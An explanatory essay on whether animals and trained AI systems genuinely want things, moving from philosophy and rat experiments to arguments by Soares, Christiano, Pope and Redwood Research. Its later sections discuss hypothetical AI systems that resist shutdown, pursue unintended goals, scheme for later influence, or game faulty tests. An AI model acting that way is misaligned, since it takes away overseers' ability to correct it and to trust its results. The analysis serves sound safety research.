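Evolution has also reduced the nervous systems of some lineages. Mussels and clams descend from molluscs with heads, but they have no head and only a few small clusters of nerve cells. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, evolved from relatives of jellyfish and have lost all their nerve cells. As a larva, a sea squirt swims with the help of a tiny brain, but it later attaches itself to a rock and breaks down most of that brain.

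These cases fit the argument as long as the argument is that the benefits of nerve cells must outweigh the energy they use. An animal that filters food from passing water, or absorbs it from a host, meets fewer problems that movement could solve, and its nerve cells use energy even when it rarely needs them. But it is easy to explain a loss after the fact. A stronger test would be to identify lineages whose way of life has become simpler and predict, before anyone examines the animals, which of their senses and nerve cells have shrunk.

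Flexibility can be a disadvantage in active animals too. In *The quick are the dead*, pheasants learned which choice earned food, then had to switch when the rule changed. The birds that were slower to switch survived longer after release into the wild. This may be because birds that quickly abandon an old lesson also abandon a good one after a little bad luck, though the study did not establish this. The correlation is as open to other explanations as the one between brain size and survival, but it is a reason not to assume that the animals that do best in a test will also do best outside it.

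Most living matter, measured by carbon, has no nervous system. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants contain about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, bacteria about 70 and animals about 2. Plants and bacteria respond to their surroundings, and *E. coli* showed some persistence and plasticity in Lee and McShea's measurements. But they have long flourished without anything like the map a driver uses to plan a route. If selection favoured more flexible behaviour everywhere, animals that learn and plan would make up a larger share of life.

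## Is an animal that behaves as though it wants something really wanting it?

Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it would have favoured Mery and Kawecki's flies for avoiding the bitter fruit whether or not they wanted anything. The evidence that animals evolved to behave as though they want things therefore doesn't settle whether any of them really do. Philosophers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about what a want is.

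### Wants as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an animal has wants if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it does. We assume that it believes roughly what it ought to, given what it has seen, and then work out what it would sensibly do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It lets us predict that a cat beside a mousehole will pounce when the mouse comes out, even if we know almost nothing about the cat's brain. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he called anything whose behaviour we can predict this way an intentional system, but added that it counts as one only relative to the method an observer is using.

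Dennett thought wants were real patterns in behaviour, not just something an observer reads into it. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee exactly which buttons he would press to place an order, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market.

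The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, and Dennett was willing to apply it there. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected to this in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Suppose a thermostat's switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* points out that this one mechanism explains everything we might explain by saying the thermostat aims at 68°F, so talk of a goal adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single mechanism explains all of these behaviors and only these, so we need to mention food to say what they have in common.

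Bennett's condition is stricter than plasticity. *E. coli* can reach food from many starting points, but it does so mainly through one mechanism, changing direction less often when conditions are improving. The bacterium therefore seems more like the thermostat than the animal.

Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates real wants from apparent ones, though some cases are clearly one or the other. He adds that if something could behave in every respect as if it had wants without having them, no experiment on behaviour could detect the difference.

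### Looking for the want inside

Most other accounts identify a desire with some state of the animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. On this theory, a person desires tea if she is disposed to get some, whatever she feels about it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes two main rivals. In one, the essence of desire is pleasure, and in the other it is the capacity to learn from rewards.

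If a disposition to act is enough for desire, a great many animals have desires, but it may not be enough. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or the news and sees nothing good in having the radios on. He seems to have a strange compulsion rather than a desire, and one could say the same of a moth circling a lamp.

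A theory based on pleasure can exclude the radio man, but it makes desire hard to establish in any animal that can't report what it enjoys. The theory may also be wrong, since pleasure could help to create desires without being what we desire. *The Addict in Us all* argues that when people enjoy a food, they typically come to desire the food itself, and that this desire then motivates them whatever pleasure they expect from eating it.

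The reward theory is easier to apply to animals. On this view, the desire for an outcome is a state that rewards whatever action led to the outcome, so the animal learns to repeat that action. A rat could meet this condition whether or not it feels pleasure, but an animal that couldn't learn would have no desires.

Many philosophers also require that the inner state represent the outcome. Okasha describes one way this could work: the animal compares a representation of the goal with its present state and acts to change its present state. But a thermostat's setting seems to do something similar, so this kind of theory needs to explain what makes a state a representation. Okasha thinks philosophers have made considerable progress on this, but he doesn't claim they have finished.

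He gives a good reason to expect such states in some animals. If inner representations cause much of what people do, the same is probably true of some other animals, because we share ancestry with them and have similar brains. One could avoid this conclusion by denying the premise, as the ethologist David McFarland did. He held that human behaviour isn't goal-directed either and that natural selection has given us the delusion that it is, but few people will find this more plausible than the idea that a rat wants food.

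### Is hunger a desire?

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives and classes hunger as a drive, even though it seems like the most obvious example of an animal wanting something. One of his reasons is that experiments show that desires and drives influence action in different ways.

One example is the rats whose thirst affected how they worked for sugar solution only after they had drunk it while thirsty. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson reported something similar for illness. Giving rats an aversion to a food did not make them work less for it unless they had come into contact with the food again afterwards. (Experimenters who pair the food with illness several times give the rats this contact along the way.)

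If thirst were itself a desire that directed the rats' work, it should have immediately changed what they did. Matthen's *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* summarises Butlin's view that a drive such as hunger affects action indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. A hungry rat at a lever may still desire the pellets.

Matthen disagrees, and argues that hunger is a desire to eat that does not derive from any other desire. The body can warm itself by shivering, which needs no decision, but to get food it has to motivate the animal to eat. Matthen imagines one person who doesn't eat because he is too absorbed in a difficult paper to notice his hunger, and another who notices it but puts off lunch to get to an examination. A compulsion or a habit could have worked on the first person without his noticing it. Satisfying hunger is also rewarding, so a hungry visitor who finds good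 food in an obscure street will probably go back next time.

These are good reasons for calling human hunger a desire. They are weaker for a rat's hunger, because Matthen assumes without further argument that what motivates an animal corresponds to what gives a person a reason. A rat that puts off eating because a cat is near may be weighing one desire against another, but a fixed ranking of drives would produce the same behavior.

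The disagreement is partly about words. Matthen traces it to different ideas of what it takes for one desire to derive from another. But the experiments show that "the rat wants to eat" can be true before "the rat wants what this lever produces" becomes true.

### Fact, projection or heuristic

Okasha considers three ways to interpret any statement that an organism has a goal. It may be an objective fact, a human projection that science should do without, or a heuristic that is not literally true but helps biologists find things out. His answer depends on the kind of statement.

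He doubts that "goal" refers to a single objective property if the word covers everything from the growth of an embryo to the migration of a swallow. He thinks the claim that an animal acts from something like beliefs and desires is probably true of some animals and a projection onto others. He regards talk of goals as a useful heuristic for biologists explaining why a behaviour evolved.

For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha says that the bee "does not really want anything" and is only responding to its hormones. The biologist's statement describes the function of egg-eating, not the bee's motivation. Okasha bases his view on the bee's simple nervous system and rigid behaviour, which seems reasonable for egg-eating but is not enough to support a claim about everything bees do. It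 is still an open question whether bees respond to an odour for the sake of the sugar it signals.

The heuristic of treating an organism as though it wants something works because most of its traits contribute to the same end, its own reproduction, and it fails when traits serve conflicting ends. An ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The rest of the ant's behaviour, such as its foraging, still serves the ant. Okasha writes that it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals.

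If "the ant wants to climb" is a statement about why the behaviour evolved, it is false, because climbing benefits the fluke. But if wanting depends on the inner state that drives the behaviour, it doesn't matter whose genes benefit. An ant with the right kind of state would want to reach the top of the grass even if that was bad for it.

### The robot lawnmower

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* raises another doubt, which is whether an animal's goal-directed behaviour is its own. A robot lawnmower doesn't cause its own behaviour in any interesting sense, because its designers settled in advance how it would respond. The paper argues that the same is true of any animal whose goal-directed behaviour is a product of natural selection. It expresses the idea as a function:

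B = f(Γ)

Γ stands for everything the animal senses, B for what it does and f for the rule that connects them. Selection shaped f over many generations and so has, in effect, "pre-decided" how the animal will respond to each type of situation. The paper makes an exception for cases where selection could not do this, for instance because the environment is new or the animal's inherited goals don't determine what to do. The animal then has to weigh several goals and break the tie itself, which the paper calls deliberation and regards as a better model of agency than the pursuit of a single goal.

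The fact that selection produced an animal's behavior doesn't show that the animal has no wants. Human thirst is a product of selection too, and nobody concludes that people don't want water. Selection also differs from a designer in that it has no goals. A lawnmower cuts grass because somebody else wants a short lawn, but when a frog heads for the air, there is no one else whose goal it could be.

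The exception for new environments also covers more behaviour than it may seem to. No rat's ancestors ever met a lever or an injection of lithium chloride, so selection can't have determined that a particular rat would stop pressing for a particular pellet. The exception would disappear if we replied that selection determined the rule by which rats learn, and that this rule and the rat's experience determine what it does, because the same could be said of behaviour in every new environment.

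To prevent this, the paper cites a proof that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in general. But the proof is about finding the best policy, which an animal doesn't need. A simple inherited rule can produce some response in any situation, and often a good enough one.

### Wanting without liking

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists saw hunger and thirst as unpleasant states that drive an animal to do whatever ends them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* compares this view with William James's remark that happiness is only the absence of the restrictive sensations we usually have. The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge has helped to replace it with the view that rewards and the cues for them attract the animal.

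*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates three things that usually occur together. "Liking" is the pleasurable impact of a reward, "wanting" is the attraction of the reward and its cues, and learning links cues, actions and results. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not involve any thought about a goal. He measures "liking" by an animal's reactions, which might occur without conscious pleasure. Sugar, for example, makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, whereas a disgusting taste makes it gape and shake its head.

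In the 1990s Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain areas that matter most for reward. Such rats will starve beside food unless someone feeds them, yet they reacted normally to sugar. They apparently still "liked" it without "wanting" it. The reverse may happen in addiction. Matthen cites work by Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton on addicts who crave a drug they don't like. Matthen thinks such a craving falls short of a typical desire, because on some accounts the addict can't offer it as a reason for taking the drug.

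Intense pursuit is therefore poor evidence of enjoyment. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers makes a related distinction between desires that involve feeling and goal states, which many philosophers treat as the same thing.

### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether "wanting" can change without any new experience of the reward. They used 12 rats, each with a small tube through which the experimenters could put liquid into its mouth:

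1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a solution of 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as seawater, then flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar and a third signalled nothing. The rat did not have to do anything to get the liquids.
2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.
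3. Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of a severe lack of salt. The rats had never been in this state before.
4. The next day, the levers appeared again without any liquid.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the lever that signalled nothing. Some days later, when their salt levels were normal again, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

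A rat that had stored only how bad the lever's consequences were should have kept away until it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. These rats must have stored something about *what* was coming, a salty taste, and the value of that taste must have depended on what their bodies needed at the time. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which comes to this if we leave out rewards further in the future:

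present attraction = learned value + log κ

κ represents the state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the attraction equals the learned value. If that value is −3 and the need for salt raises log κ to 5, the attraction becomes +2. Multiplying −3 by a large number would only have made the lever more repulsive, which is why the formula adds a quantity instead. The formula doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. For that, the rat's brain has to connect the right lever with saltiness.

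Before the injections, the rats' behaviour could not show whether they remembered the taste or only that something bad was coming, because either memory would have made them avoid the lever. The result is good evidence of an inner state that represents an outcome, which representational theories of wanting require. Dennett could accept this too, because the evidence is still behaviour, and someone who supposes that a rat short of salt wants salt will predict its behaviour correctly.

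The experiment is weaker evidence that "wanting" is separate from "liking", because more than 80 per cent of the rats also made "liking" reactions to the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. Robinson and Berridge note that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

Nibbling a lever also doesn't bring any salt. The rats resemble Hershberger's chicks, which ran after food that their running drove away. In earlier experiments, rats that needed salt did not perform actions that had produced it until they had tasted it again, much as thirsty rats had to taste the sugar solution. A rat can apparently find a cue for salt attractive before it knows that salt is worth working for. Asking simply whether the rat wants salt confuses these two states.

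### Do frustrated goals matter in themselves?

An animal has moral status if how we treat it matters for the animal's own sake. Whether moral status depends on feelings or on goals is a separate question from whether the animal has wants.

On one view, only the capacity to feel counts. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer, while a stone has no such interest because nothing done to it can affect its welfare.

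The best argument for this view is that without feeling, nothing seems to matter *to* the animal. Someone who holds a torpedo back from a ship frustrates a goal in Nagel's sense, and the torpedo may keep turning towards the ship until its fuel runs out. Nobody thinks this wrongs the torpedo, and making it more persistent or giving it more routes to the ship would not obviously change that. If the torpedo could suffer when it failed, we would have a reason to care about holding it back.

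On the other view, having goals that others can frustrate matters in itself. Its supporters can point out that people care about more than their own feelings. For example, a woman may want her children to do well after her death, and not just want to die believing that they will. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined conscious beings who have aims but feel no pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work.

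Shelly Kagan goes further in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He imagines a planet of machines that arose naturally and have families, art and politics, but no experiences. A visiting scientist is about to cut open a young one while its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be wrong to cut it open, and concludes that agency can give a being moral status even if it feels nothing.

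This is a powerful case, but it is hard to picture the mother pleading without picturing her as distressed, which the example rules out. We may therefore be reacting to a feeling we have added ourselves. The machines also make plans and care about one another's lives, so even if Kagan is right about them, it doesn't follow that persistently swimming towards food gives a bacterium moral status.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes what a person is merely disposed to try to get, which they want only in a behavioural sense, from what genuinely attracts them. He argues that only getting things of the second kind makes a person's life go better. This seems right about Quinn's radio man, who gains nothing when another radio comes on. If the same is true of animals, behaving as though it wants something is not enough to give an animal anything to lose.

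In practice, the two views agree about most mammals and birds, which probably have both feelings and goals. They are more likely to disagree about insects. Proof that bees work for sugar because of its current value to them would give a supporter of Kagan's view a reason to treat them better, but a supporter of Singer's view would still ask whether the bees feel anything.

The two views can also disagree about a rat that keeps working for a drug that no longer gives it any pleasure, and that feels no distress when the drug fails to come. Withholding the drug does the rat no harm if only feelings matter, but may do some if frustrated goals matter in themselves. Heathwood's answer would depend on whether "wanting", in Berridge's sense, is genuine attraction or only a disposition to act, and we can't tell which from the rat's behaviour at the lever.

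## Does the evolutionary argument carry over to trained AI systems?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about wasps and beavers to make a prediction about artificial intelligence. *Learning to Want*, a page on their book's website, predicts that AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to behave as though they want things, whether or not they have anything like human feelings.

The comparison with animals rests on how developers make AI systems. Nobody writes the systems' behaviour by hand, just as nobody designed the frog's escape from the jar. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. They then usually give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more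 likely, which is called reinforcement learning.

### From long tasks to wantlike behaviour

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (Soares, 2023), Soares observed that AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. They also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Together with what he and Yudkowsky wrote in 2025, his reasoning is roughly this:

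1. Training, like natural selection, keeps whatever succeeds.
2. Long and varied tasks involve obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
3. A system that went off towards a different target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so it has to keep returning to the same one.
4. Systems that succeed at such tasks will therefore behave as though they want things.

A system that reliably finishes a task whatever gets in the way is already behaving as though it wants to finish it, so Soares was right to call the connection almost tautological. It remains uncertain whether training will produce a general strategy, and this depends on the same conditions as it does in animals. On a narrow set of tasks, stored routines might score as well as planning, as they did for Mugan and MacIver's prey in open water. A network that meets far more situations than it can memorise has more to gain from a general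 strategy, like the animals in Dridi and Lehmann's model.

Planning may also require fewer extra resources in a network than in an animal. A mouse needs food to run extra brain tissue, but a network has the same number of parameters whether it uses them for routines or for planning. Planning is therefore a disadvantage in training only if it takes up parameters or computing time that would have improved performance more if used another way. This makes it more plausible that small amounts of planning are useful in AI systems than in mice.

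### The goal need not be the one developers had in mind

Soares made a separate claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument. A system has to pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but it need not be the one its developers trained it towards or asked for. He wrote that aliens watching early humans might have thought people were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, until people invented contraception. He thinks an AI system's goal is very unlikely to be exactly what the programmers intended, and will more probably be a messy mix of things that went along with success in training.

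Either claim could be true without the other. A system could persistently pursue exactly the outcome its developers intended, or it could acquire an unintended goal and be bad at achieving it. The danger Soares describes requires both. If people discover that a capable system has the wrong goal, they will try to shut it down, and a system that is good at getting round obstacles may find a way to avoid being shut down.

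### A chess program and an overturned table

A chess program can win from many positions and against many replies. If checkmate is the goal and the opponent's moves are the obstacles, its behaviour is wantlike. But if someone overturns the table, the program does nothing to resume the game, such as calling for help or looking for another board. If someone sets up a different position, it just calculates a move for that one.

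Some of Soares's readers took this as proof that a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Soares had already said that a chess program steering towards checkmate shows a certain type of wantlike behaviour. Both descriptions are accurate, because any system's persistence covers only some range of disturbances. The program can deal with any legal move, but its world-model contains only positions and moves, so it can't represent an overturned table or search for a response to one.

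The example suggests that a task's openness to outside events matters, as well as its length. A chess game may last for a hundred moves, but nothing outside the rules can affect the program's calculations. Suppliers, weather and local officials can all interfere with building a factory. A system that could manage the whole project would need a world-model that includes people, and it could then represent somebody's decision to stop the project as an obstacle. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger for tasks like this than for chess.

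We can't infer a trained system's goal from what its developers hoped to gain by training it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction in *If Anyone Builds It* with the chess program Deep Blue. Its engineers wanted to beat Garry Kasparov, become famous among scientists and get promoted at IBM, while the program searched through possible moves and steered the chessboard. They explain that it would be a mistake to think the engineers were searching through the moves themselves or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous.

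### An outcome named in the prompt

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's essay with the example of a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" The system will find good routes to X and suggest ways round any obstacles, and it will do the same for Y if someone asks about Y instead. It is good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, but it may have no goal of its own.

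Christiano argued that if we say a system "wants" whatever its prompt asks for, then people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

One answer comes from an earlier comment by Soares, which another reader quoted in the discussion. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to work out a full plan in advance. A biologist can't write down what she will do after every possible result of every experiment, and a chess program can't print all its moves before the game starts. Any useful plan must therefore include something that keeps reasoning as events unfold.

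But other readers pointed out that one could ask the system the same question again at each step, which does seem possible. The whole arrangement of asking, acting and reporting back would then steer towards X, even if the model inside it did not. The arrangement's behaviour would be wantlike, but its goal would be written down where people could read and replace it.

Another participant agreed that this would be very safe but said it would still count as wanting. On this view, Soares had claimed only that capable systems want things, and whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. That is a fair defence of what Soares wrote, but anyone who makes it also concedes much of what Christiano cared about, because a system whose goal anyone can change is far less worrying than one that resists change.

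An AI system's goals may depend on how developers train it. One commenter imagined training a system for a six-month project by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how promising its actions looked. This training would do little to give the system the six-month outcome as a goal. The system would be more likely to aim at actions that look good to the reviewer, which might make it less effective. The commenter accepted that people could lose control of the goal if most of a system's power came from extensive reinforcement learning.

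Christiano also expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thought that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied it in training. He did not think this had much to do with task length, and he said that each newly trained language model provides evidence about it.

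The two sides had trouble agreeing on a test. One commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI systems could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if AI systems could do this, ones about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could too. Nobody could say how to measure "tool-like", so even a clear result would not have settled the argument. A version of the devaluation experiment might be a better test. Experimenters could withdraw or replace the goal halfway through a long task, then see whether the system still worked towards the old one.

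### How similar are selection and training?

Natural selection and training both favour whatever scores well, but they differ in ways that affect what we can infer from one to the other:

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Reproduction over a whole life | Each prediction of text, then each attempt at a task |
| What carries over | Genes, and culture in some species | All the parameters, from one training step to the next |
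| Learning within a lifetime | Ranges from very little to most of what an adult human knows | Almost everything, if training counts as the lifetime |
| Who designs the environment | Nobody | Developers, who choose the texts, tasks and scores |

Natural selection and training differ in how much information they get from a score. Selection gives one result for an entire animal, so a better planner with a weak immune system may leave no young. Training usually calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, so it can accumulate slight improvements without waiting for a lucky mutation. But when a task takes days and is scored only once, at the end, it is hard to tell which actions helped. An animal that tried to learn by counting its offspring would have the same difficulty. Developers who reward intermediate steps are choosing proxies for success, much as selection did.

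*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) examines what carries over from evolution to AI. Proponents of the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves safety measures behind, often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation as a precedent. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small changes a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step in that time.

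In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Pope calculates that once human culture could preserve even one part in 10,000 of what people learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than through genes alone. AI training doesn't have this loss between generations, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Pope thinks a rapid jump in AI capabilities is possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but he does not think human evolution is evidence for it.

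### Is contraception the right comparison?

Pope also rejects contraception as evidence about the goals of AI systems. Soares's example treats humanity as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. But a person who uses contraception has a brain that learned in the modern world from birth, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs rather than one trained system that went wrong in a new environment.

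*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) similarly divides the process into an inner algorithm and an outer algorithm that edits it. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm chooses the moves and the outer one edits it to play better. In human evolution, the brain is the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one. But the brain is itself a learning algorithm, and Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves. On that assumption, the programmers correspond to natural selection, and training corresponds to a person's learning over a lifetime.

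This moves Soares's problem but doesn't solve it. Byrnes has elsewhere imagined evolution as a designer who gave people sensible tastes for the foods around them and would be surprised by ice cream and Coca-Cola. Programmers who choose what to reward could be similarly surprised.

Pope's objection works well against examples that depend on what people learn, but less well against the beetles on beer bottles. If a male beetle inherits most of what attracts it to a female, selection shaped its behaviour in one environment and the beetle carried that behaviour into another. That is closer to a network whose parameters no longer change after training. But the beetle can't plan, so we can learn little from it about how a more flexible system would behave.

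Pope also argues that selection could not favour people who valued genetic fitness, because no early human had that concept. A language model has learned concepts of what people want from a great deal of writing, and training might attach its goals to those concepts. This difference is real and somewhat encouraging, but the same writing also describes tests, scores and rewards, so a model could come to pursue those instead.

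Pope prefers a comparison with human learning, but even this gives Soares some support. Pope notes that most people would refuse to press a button that gave their brains the greatest possible reward but killed someone in their family, because they value the family member rather than the reward signal that helped to train them. Still, what people value usually stays close to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, is unlikely to want a world without them. So human learning suggests that a system's goals will differ from its training signal, but not that they will be wildly different from anything its developers wanted.

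*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the more basic complaint that evolution is not a person and has no goals for anyone to depart from. Defenders of the argument have to treat fitness as something like a loss function, the number that training is meant to minimize. This complaint seems easier to answer and less important, because Soares can restate his claim without giving evolution a goal, by saying that selection for one effect can produce animals that pursue another.

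Pope compares learning from evolution to learning from a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can ignore those explosions, since they would never make that mistake. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because it would let us dismiss any case whose cause we understand and do not find in AI.

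Pope's standard is reasonable when the cause of an evolutionary outcome is absent from AI training, as it may be for the jump in human capabilities. But training and natural selection both use a score that can't distinguish an intended goal from something that usually accompanies it. Evolution therefore shows that such a process can produce unintended goals, though not how often training will.

Some fears about AI assume a closer resemblance to evolved creatures. *The Selfish Machine* explains why one might expect intelligent aliens to be selfish and hungry for power, since they too would have come from ruthless competition. It also reports the optimists' reply that the analogy doesn't hold for AI. Soares's argument doesn't require this kind of selfishness, because a system that persistently pursued a harmless-sounding goal could also resist interruption.

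### Which motivations would training reward?

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed the behavioural selection model, which relies less on the history of animals. They ask which motivations would produce behaviour that leads training to strengthen those same motivations. Training scores what a system does, so, like natural selection, it can't directly distinguish between motivations that lead to identical behaviour.

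Suppose developers train a system to write software and score it with automatic tests. In 95 tasks out of 100, the tests accept exactly the programs that the user would want. In the other five, the tests are faulty and reject a correct program. With equal skill, systems with different motivations would get these invented scores:

| What the system is trying to do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Give the user a correct program | 95 |
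| Pass the tests | 100 |
| Gain influence after training, by passing the tests now | 100 |
| Give the user a correct program, except where the tests are faulty | 100 |

Training slightly favours every other motivation over the one the developers intended. Wanting to pass the tests is close to what Christiano expected. A system that seeks later influence passes the tests only to gain that influence, which researchers call scheming. The last row is a patchwork of motivations that happens to fit the scoring. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these three is most likely.

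Which motivation emerges must then depend on something else, such as which ones a network acquires most easily or already has after learning to predict human writing. Training may also stop before a small difference in reward has had much effect. Developers, unlike natural selection, can also notice the faulty tests and repair them. All four motivations would then score 100, so the repair would remove the pressure against the intended motivation but wouldn't guarantee that the system has it. The model helps list the possibilities, but only evidence from real systems can show which of them occur.

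### Must a capable agent have a world-model?

The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison can plan because of the map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain something like that map. Their agent chooses each action based on a goal and the history of events so far. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. After each action, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each possible next state.

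A goal can consist of several subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals is its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate each probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the estimate may be wrong by about 24 percentage points when n is 11, but by only 7.5 when n is 101. An agent that handles longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

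The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The robot can press a left-hand button and aim for the door to open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and aim for more than 50. A good robot presses the right-hand button, because that goal is more likely to be met. The experimenter repeats the offer with higher numbers in place of 50, and the robot switches to the left-hand button at 70. The switch reveals how often the door opens.

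Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

None of this shows that such agents have fixed goals, because the goal in the theorem is an input, like the address a passenger gives to a taxi driver. The same agent must do well whichever goal it receives, so it is much more like the system Christiano described than like an animal that always seeks food. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do without a goal, or whether it would resist a new one. An agent that pursued only one outcome might not be general enough for the theorem to apply.

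The theorem doesn't prove that the agent plans, either. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's choices encode a world-model, but not what the agent uses it for. A driver who had memorised the turns for all 380 trips in the town would contain a map in a similar sense, because someone could redraw many of the streets from those turns. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to achieve goals in its next step doesn't have to contain a world-model.

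Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might explain why animals evolved many advanced mental abilities. An animal that had to solve simple navigation problems at the first attempt, perhaps because a mistake could kill it, would need a world-model, which could also support other kinds of reasoning. Biologists might then not need social life or uncertain food supplies to explain those abilities. But the theorem shows only what an animal would need to succeed at such problems. It doesn't show that a world-model would be worth the energy and time it takes, or that any animal has to cope with as many different goals as the theorem assumes.

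In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything around them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) narrowed the result. When the range of possible goals is large, a few very hard ones can make a guarantee that covers them all too weak to be useful, and an agent may need an accurate model only of the parts of its environment that matter for the goals it can reach. A digger wasp may be like this, since she remembers her nests well but appears to have no model of an experimenter who moves her prey.

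## Do today's AI systems pursue outcomes around obstacles?

If Soares is right that long tasks go together with wanting, AI systems should behave more as though they want things as they complete longer tasks. The tasks have become longer, but it is harder to tell whether this behaviour has increased, because it has to be measured separately from skill.

### From minutes to hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve programming, machine learning and computer security. It gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the model's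 success to how long tasks take people. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unaided, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
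| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

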